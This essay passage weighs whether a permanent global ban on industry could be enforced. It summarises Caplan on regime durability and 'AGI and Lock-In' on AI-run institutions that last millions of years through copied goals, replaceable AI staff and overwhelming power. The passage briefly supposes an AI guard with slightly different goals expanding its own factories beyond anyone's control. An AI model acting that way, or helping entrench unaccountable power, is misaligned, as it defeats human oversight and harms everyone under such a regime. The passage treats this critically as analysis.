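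Enforcers without advanced technology would also lack most of the tools that Caplan fears could keep a regime in power. He doubts that better surveillance of ordinary people would make a regime last much longer, because the people who end it are secret doubters near the top. But brain scans might one day expose those doubters, genetic testing might keep them out of the ruling party, and a leader whose life doctors could extend indefinitely would need no successor.

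But the enforcers would not have to be totalitarian. Caplan argues in a footnote that merely authoritarian governments suffer much less from comparison with the outside world, because many of them give their people a reasonable life. A government that banned little except tall furnaces might keep its officials loyal more easily than Stalin's successors did.

A world government that enforced the ban could still become worse. Caplan warns that extreme pessimism about the environment could be used to justify a "Green totalitarianism", and a permanent ban on industry would give a world government an excellent excuse for it. An essay for the Cato Institute adds that people who suffered under a world government could not move to another country. Some would submit, but others would have more reason to rebel because they could not leave.

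### Institutions run by AI

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make an institution last for millions of years, or even trillions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of work that human minds do. Lock-in on this scale would far exceed anything Caplan considers. They argue only that it would become technically possible and don't recommend it.

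The institution would first have to preserve its goals. A human institution keeps them in texts, which later generations reinterpret, and in people, who die. Computers can copy a file exactly and compare the copies to find errors. Suppose an institution keeps three copies, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a particular error between checks, and always uses the version that most copies share. The chance that most copies contain the error is then about 3 in a million, and more copies would reduce it further. The institution could also store entire minds this way, which might be AI systems or detailed simulations of human brains, and consult them whenever the founders' instructions were unclear.

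The institution would then need staff who shared those goals. AI systems do not age, so it would never have to choose a successor. If a system's goals seemed to be drifting, others could compare it with a stored original or replace it with a fresh copy. This would deal with the kind of secret doubters who brought down the regimes Caplan describes.

Finally, the institution would have to survive. It could keep copies of itself in so many places that no earthquake or asteroid would destroy them all. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, no rival on Earth could grow strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues treat an equally advanced civilization from beyond Earth as one of the few remaining threats.

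Copying protects only against errors that the copies don't share. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the original instructions contain a disastrous mistake, making a million perfect copies doesn't reduce that chance. The world would also change in ways the founders had not foreseen. An order to prevent industry doesn't settle whether a village may attach a generator to its watermill, and a stored mind might answer differently after hearing about ten thousand years of events. Restoring it from the original would keep its values the same, but the institution would still have to decide what to tell it.

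The argument also depends on people being able to build AI systems that reliably have the goals they intend, which developers cannot yet do. An AI guard with slightly different goals might expand its own factories, and nobody would be left who could stop it.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI could create extremely stable societies. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it was supported only by some informal notes by Riedel, not a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-In* supplies much of the missing detail, but its claims about institutions lasting millions of years still rest on engineering arguments, since no such institution has ever existed.

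Someone would also have to gain enough power to set up such a regime. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. To ban industry, its founders would also have to lead the most technologically advanced organization on Earth, then use it to take technology away from everyone else and presumably give up their own.

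If they did, the people under their protection might plough with oxen for a million years. The guard would need computer chips, power stations, weapons and factories to replace them all, and it could never let any of these fail. Even if the guard did not count as a society, the arrangement would fail Bostrom's last challenge more completely than a human police force with radios would. The most durable enforcement yet proposed depends on the most advanced technology, so people who want a world entirely without industry would have to rely on enforcers much like those of past empires.
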